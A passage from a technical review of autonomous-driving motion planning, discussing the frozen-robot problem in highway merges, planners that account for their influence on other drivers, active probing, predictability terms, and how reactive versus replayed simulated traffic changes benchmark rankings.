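Scoring the plan itself may work better than scoring distances. Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests collected published results for eight driving systems. Scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that evaluates each system's plan, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving scores on Bench2Drive (1 would mean identical rankings). NAVSIM's progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 and its collision score 0.45, although with eight systems the 0.45 could easily be due to chance. All these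 scores concern the ego vehicle's plans, so they do not show which errors in forecasting other vehicles matter.

Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving* that a model of people needs to be most accurate about the behaviour that most affects the outcome. For following a car, the model may only need to get the range of speeds and braking right, including rare hard braking. If it leaves out hard braking, the ego vehicle will not drive defensively enough. Merging also depends on goals, signals and responses to other drivers. They add that training a model on data does not by itself show which of these matter most, so researchers have to find out separately.

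### The frozen-robot problem

A planner can also fail when its forecasts are accurate. Suppose B is in a line of cars travelling at the same speed with 12 m between them, and the ego vehicle needs a 20 m gap to merge. If the planner treats the other cars' futures as fixed, it finds no safe gap and waits. The forecast then proves correct, and the ego vehicle stays on the ramp. If it had begun to move over, B might have braked at 1.0 m/s² for four seconds, which would have widened the gap by 8 m, to 20 m.

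This is the frozen-robot problem, for which Mustafa and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause on robots in crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) describes the same failure among pedestrians at densities above one per square metre. A standard collision-avoidance method often predicts a collision at every available velocity, so the robot stops. In the paper's experiments, this method was very safe but froze far more often than the alternatives.

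The planner needs to forecast what B would do if the ego vehicle moved, so more accurate forecasts of what B does while the ego vehicle waits would not solve the problem.

### Planning with influence over others

Mustafa and colleagues' planner makes such forecasts for many possible plans:

1. It generates candidate plans by adding random changes to the ego vehicle's previous plan, and groups similar candidates.
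2. For one candidate from each group, a small version of SMART generates several futures for the surrounding vehicles. It does this step by step, so that the other vehicles can respond to the ego vehicle's movements.
3. The planner spreads each future into bell curves, weights them by probability and calculates the risk of a collision.
4. It gives each candidate a cost for collision risk, leaving the route and driving at the wrong speed. It then averages the candidates' controls, with weights proportional to the exponential of minus the scaled cost.

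The ego vehicle carries out the first step of the result, then the planner starts again.

The researchers compared this with four other ways of using the same forecaster and basic planner. The table shows results from 20 simulated ramp merges, in which the other drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| How the planner uses forecasts | Collisions | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ego vehicle's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
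| Considers only the ego vehicle's previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Considers each candidate, with one future per vehicle | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Considers each candidate, with several futures and fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Full method, with probabilities that change over the horizon | 0% | 8.3 s |

Every version uses the same forecaster, so the differences come from how the planner uses it. The planner that ignored its own influence was the slowest, as the frozen-robot problem would suggest, but it still had collisions. The full method had none in 20 merges, but this could be luck, since a planner with a true collision rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of the same result.

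In a separate test of merging into an adjacent lane, the full method succeeded in 75% of runs, and the others in 38% to 63%. These percentages do not fit the stated 20 runs, because the lowest, 37.5% before rounding, would mean 7.5 successful merges.

#### Counting on others to give way

The three planners that accounted less completely for their influence on other drivers collided more often than the one that ignored it. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to the planners' overconfidence that other drivers would yield.

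Recorded merges can lead to such overconfidence. In the earlier example, a planner using the recorded 93% chance of yielding would calculate an expected penalty of only 7 for merging ahead. If it merged without waiting for a signal and half the unwilling drivers braked, the true expected penalty would be 35.

#### Acting to learn an intention

*Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* (Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) encourages probing by adding a bonus for information to the planner's usual aims of progress and safety. The software multiplies a forecaster's probabilities for each vehicle by the exponential of that driver's estimated reward, much as BIBeR does. It also keeps a belief about how much the driver values things like speed and distance from other cars, and the bonus is larger for actions that would change this belief more.

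In the merge, a probe could help the ego vehicle tell an ordinary driver from a bold one, which waiting cannot do. But the information is useful only if it could change the plan. At precision 1, the ego vehicle should merge behind even if it knows that B's driver is ordinary. At precision 1.2, it should merge ahead of an ordinary driver, so probing could be worthwhile. An information bonus rewards the probe in both cases.

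Mustafa and colleagues' planner has no such bonus. It favours an assertive move if the move makes the forecast futures more alike and lowers the predicted risk. However, each of its candidates is a fixed sequence of controls, so the predicted risk may be lower only because the forecaster predicts that B will give way. Zhu and colleagues' tree of reactions lets the ego vehicle plan a different response to each reaction.

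Gadginmath and colleagues simulated 200 lane changes among three other vehicles. The ego vehicle fully entered the target lane in 98% of them with probing, 82% without it and 62% with a rival planner. The simulated drivers followed the same kind of reward that the planner assumed. At an intersection where the other cars had different, learned controllers, probing raised the success rate only from 93% to 96%, though there was less room for improvement.

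Two details in the paper make it unclear how much probing contributes. The paper says the version without probing gives safety a weight of zero, although the information weight is a separate setting. This is probably a misprint, but if it is accurate, the comparison is unfair. The planner is also supposed to stop probing when a risk measure exceeds 5, but the measure can never exceed 2, so the safeguard as printed would never take effect.

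Drivers can also change their minds during a probe. In one test, the trailing driver became aggressive after seven seconds. The software detected the change 0.7 seconds later, when the ego vehicle could already complete the merge. When the driver became aggressive after two seconds, the ego vehicle got only partway into the lane.

### Being predictable to others

B's driver also has to predict the ego vehicle. In *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues have the ego vehicle apply its forecaster to itself, as a guess at what others expect it to do. The planner then minimises

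cost of the plan + λ × difference between the plan and the forecast

where λ sets the importance of being predictable. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and centres d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²). With a spread of 2 m, being 2 m from the expected position adds 0.5 to the difference, and being 4 m away adds 2. Later positions count less, because others will have updated their forecasts by then.

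Two vehicles using ordinary planners deadlocked in 30% of simulated T-junction encounters and 73% of simulated lane merges, with 30 runs of each test. With the predictability term, they never deadlocked in either test. The forecaster had learned from human driving that the merging car usually yields, which gave the two vehicles a shared convention. The benefit depends on both vehicles making similar forecasts, which cars from different manufacturers may not do.

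Chiva Gil and colleagues also tested a single predictable vehicle in four scenes from Waymo's recordings. Without the predictability term, it collided in 27% to 87% of runs, depending on the scene. With λ set to 75, it never collided, but with λ set to 120, it collided in 23% of runs in one scene.

The other cars in these scenes replayed their recorded movements, so they could not benefit from the ego vehicle's predictability. The term pulled the ego vehicle towards the path a human driver would take, and the recorded traffic had already left room for a human driver. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that driving more like a human also kept the scene closer to the forecaster's training data, which made the forecasts more reliable.

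Acting predictably can also reinforce an observer's mistake. In another test, a robot had two possible goals, and an observer initially gave a 0.7 probability to the wrong one. When λ was too high, the robot moved towards the goal the observer expected, which strengthened the observer's belief, and the robot never reached its own goal. If B's driver expects the ego vehicle to wait, too much concern for predictability would likewise keep the ego vehicle on the ramp.

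### How simulated traffic changes the rankings

All these driving results depend on how the other cars in the simulation behave. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan can replay recorded vehicles or control them with the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. Replayed cars never react, while rule-based cars follow the centre of their lane and react to the vehicles around them. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings even when the cars are rule-based. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) warns that the rule-based cars can behave unnaturally.

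*CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained on recorded driving score 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but have difficulty in rule-based traffic, where the other cars react. PDM-Closed scores above 92 in both kinds of traffic. It generates its candidate plans with the Intelligent Driver Model, so it may have an advantage when the same formula controls the traffic.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based cars with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. The table compares closed-loop scores on a random selection of scenes and on a harder selection. PlanTF is a neural planner that imitates human driving.

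| Method | Random scenes, rule-based traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Recorded path of the human driver | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

All six planners kept the same order on the random scenes, but on the hard scenes PlanTF went from 15 points behind PDM-Closed to 6 points ahead. BIBeR likewise led SPDM in learned traffic but not in rule-based traffic.

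The change also matters for the perfect-forecast test, because the other cars in its reactive scenes followed a rule-based model, the Intelligent Driver Model. A perfect forecast in those scenes predicts what that model will do, so the test cannot show how much a planner would gain from perfect forecasts of human drivers.

The human driver's recorded path provides a rough check on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The path was safe in the real traffic, but in rule-based traffic it scored below PDM-Closed on both sets of scenes. In learned traffic it scored highest on both, which suggests that the learned cars behave more like the real ones. However, the recorded path would also have an advantage if the learned cars stayed close to their own recorded paths and barely reacted to the ego vehicle.
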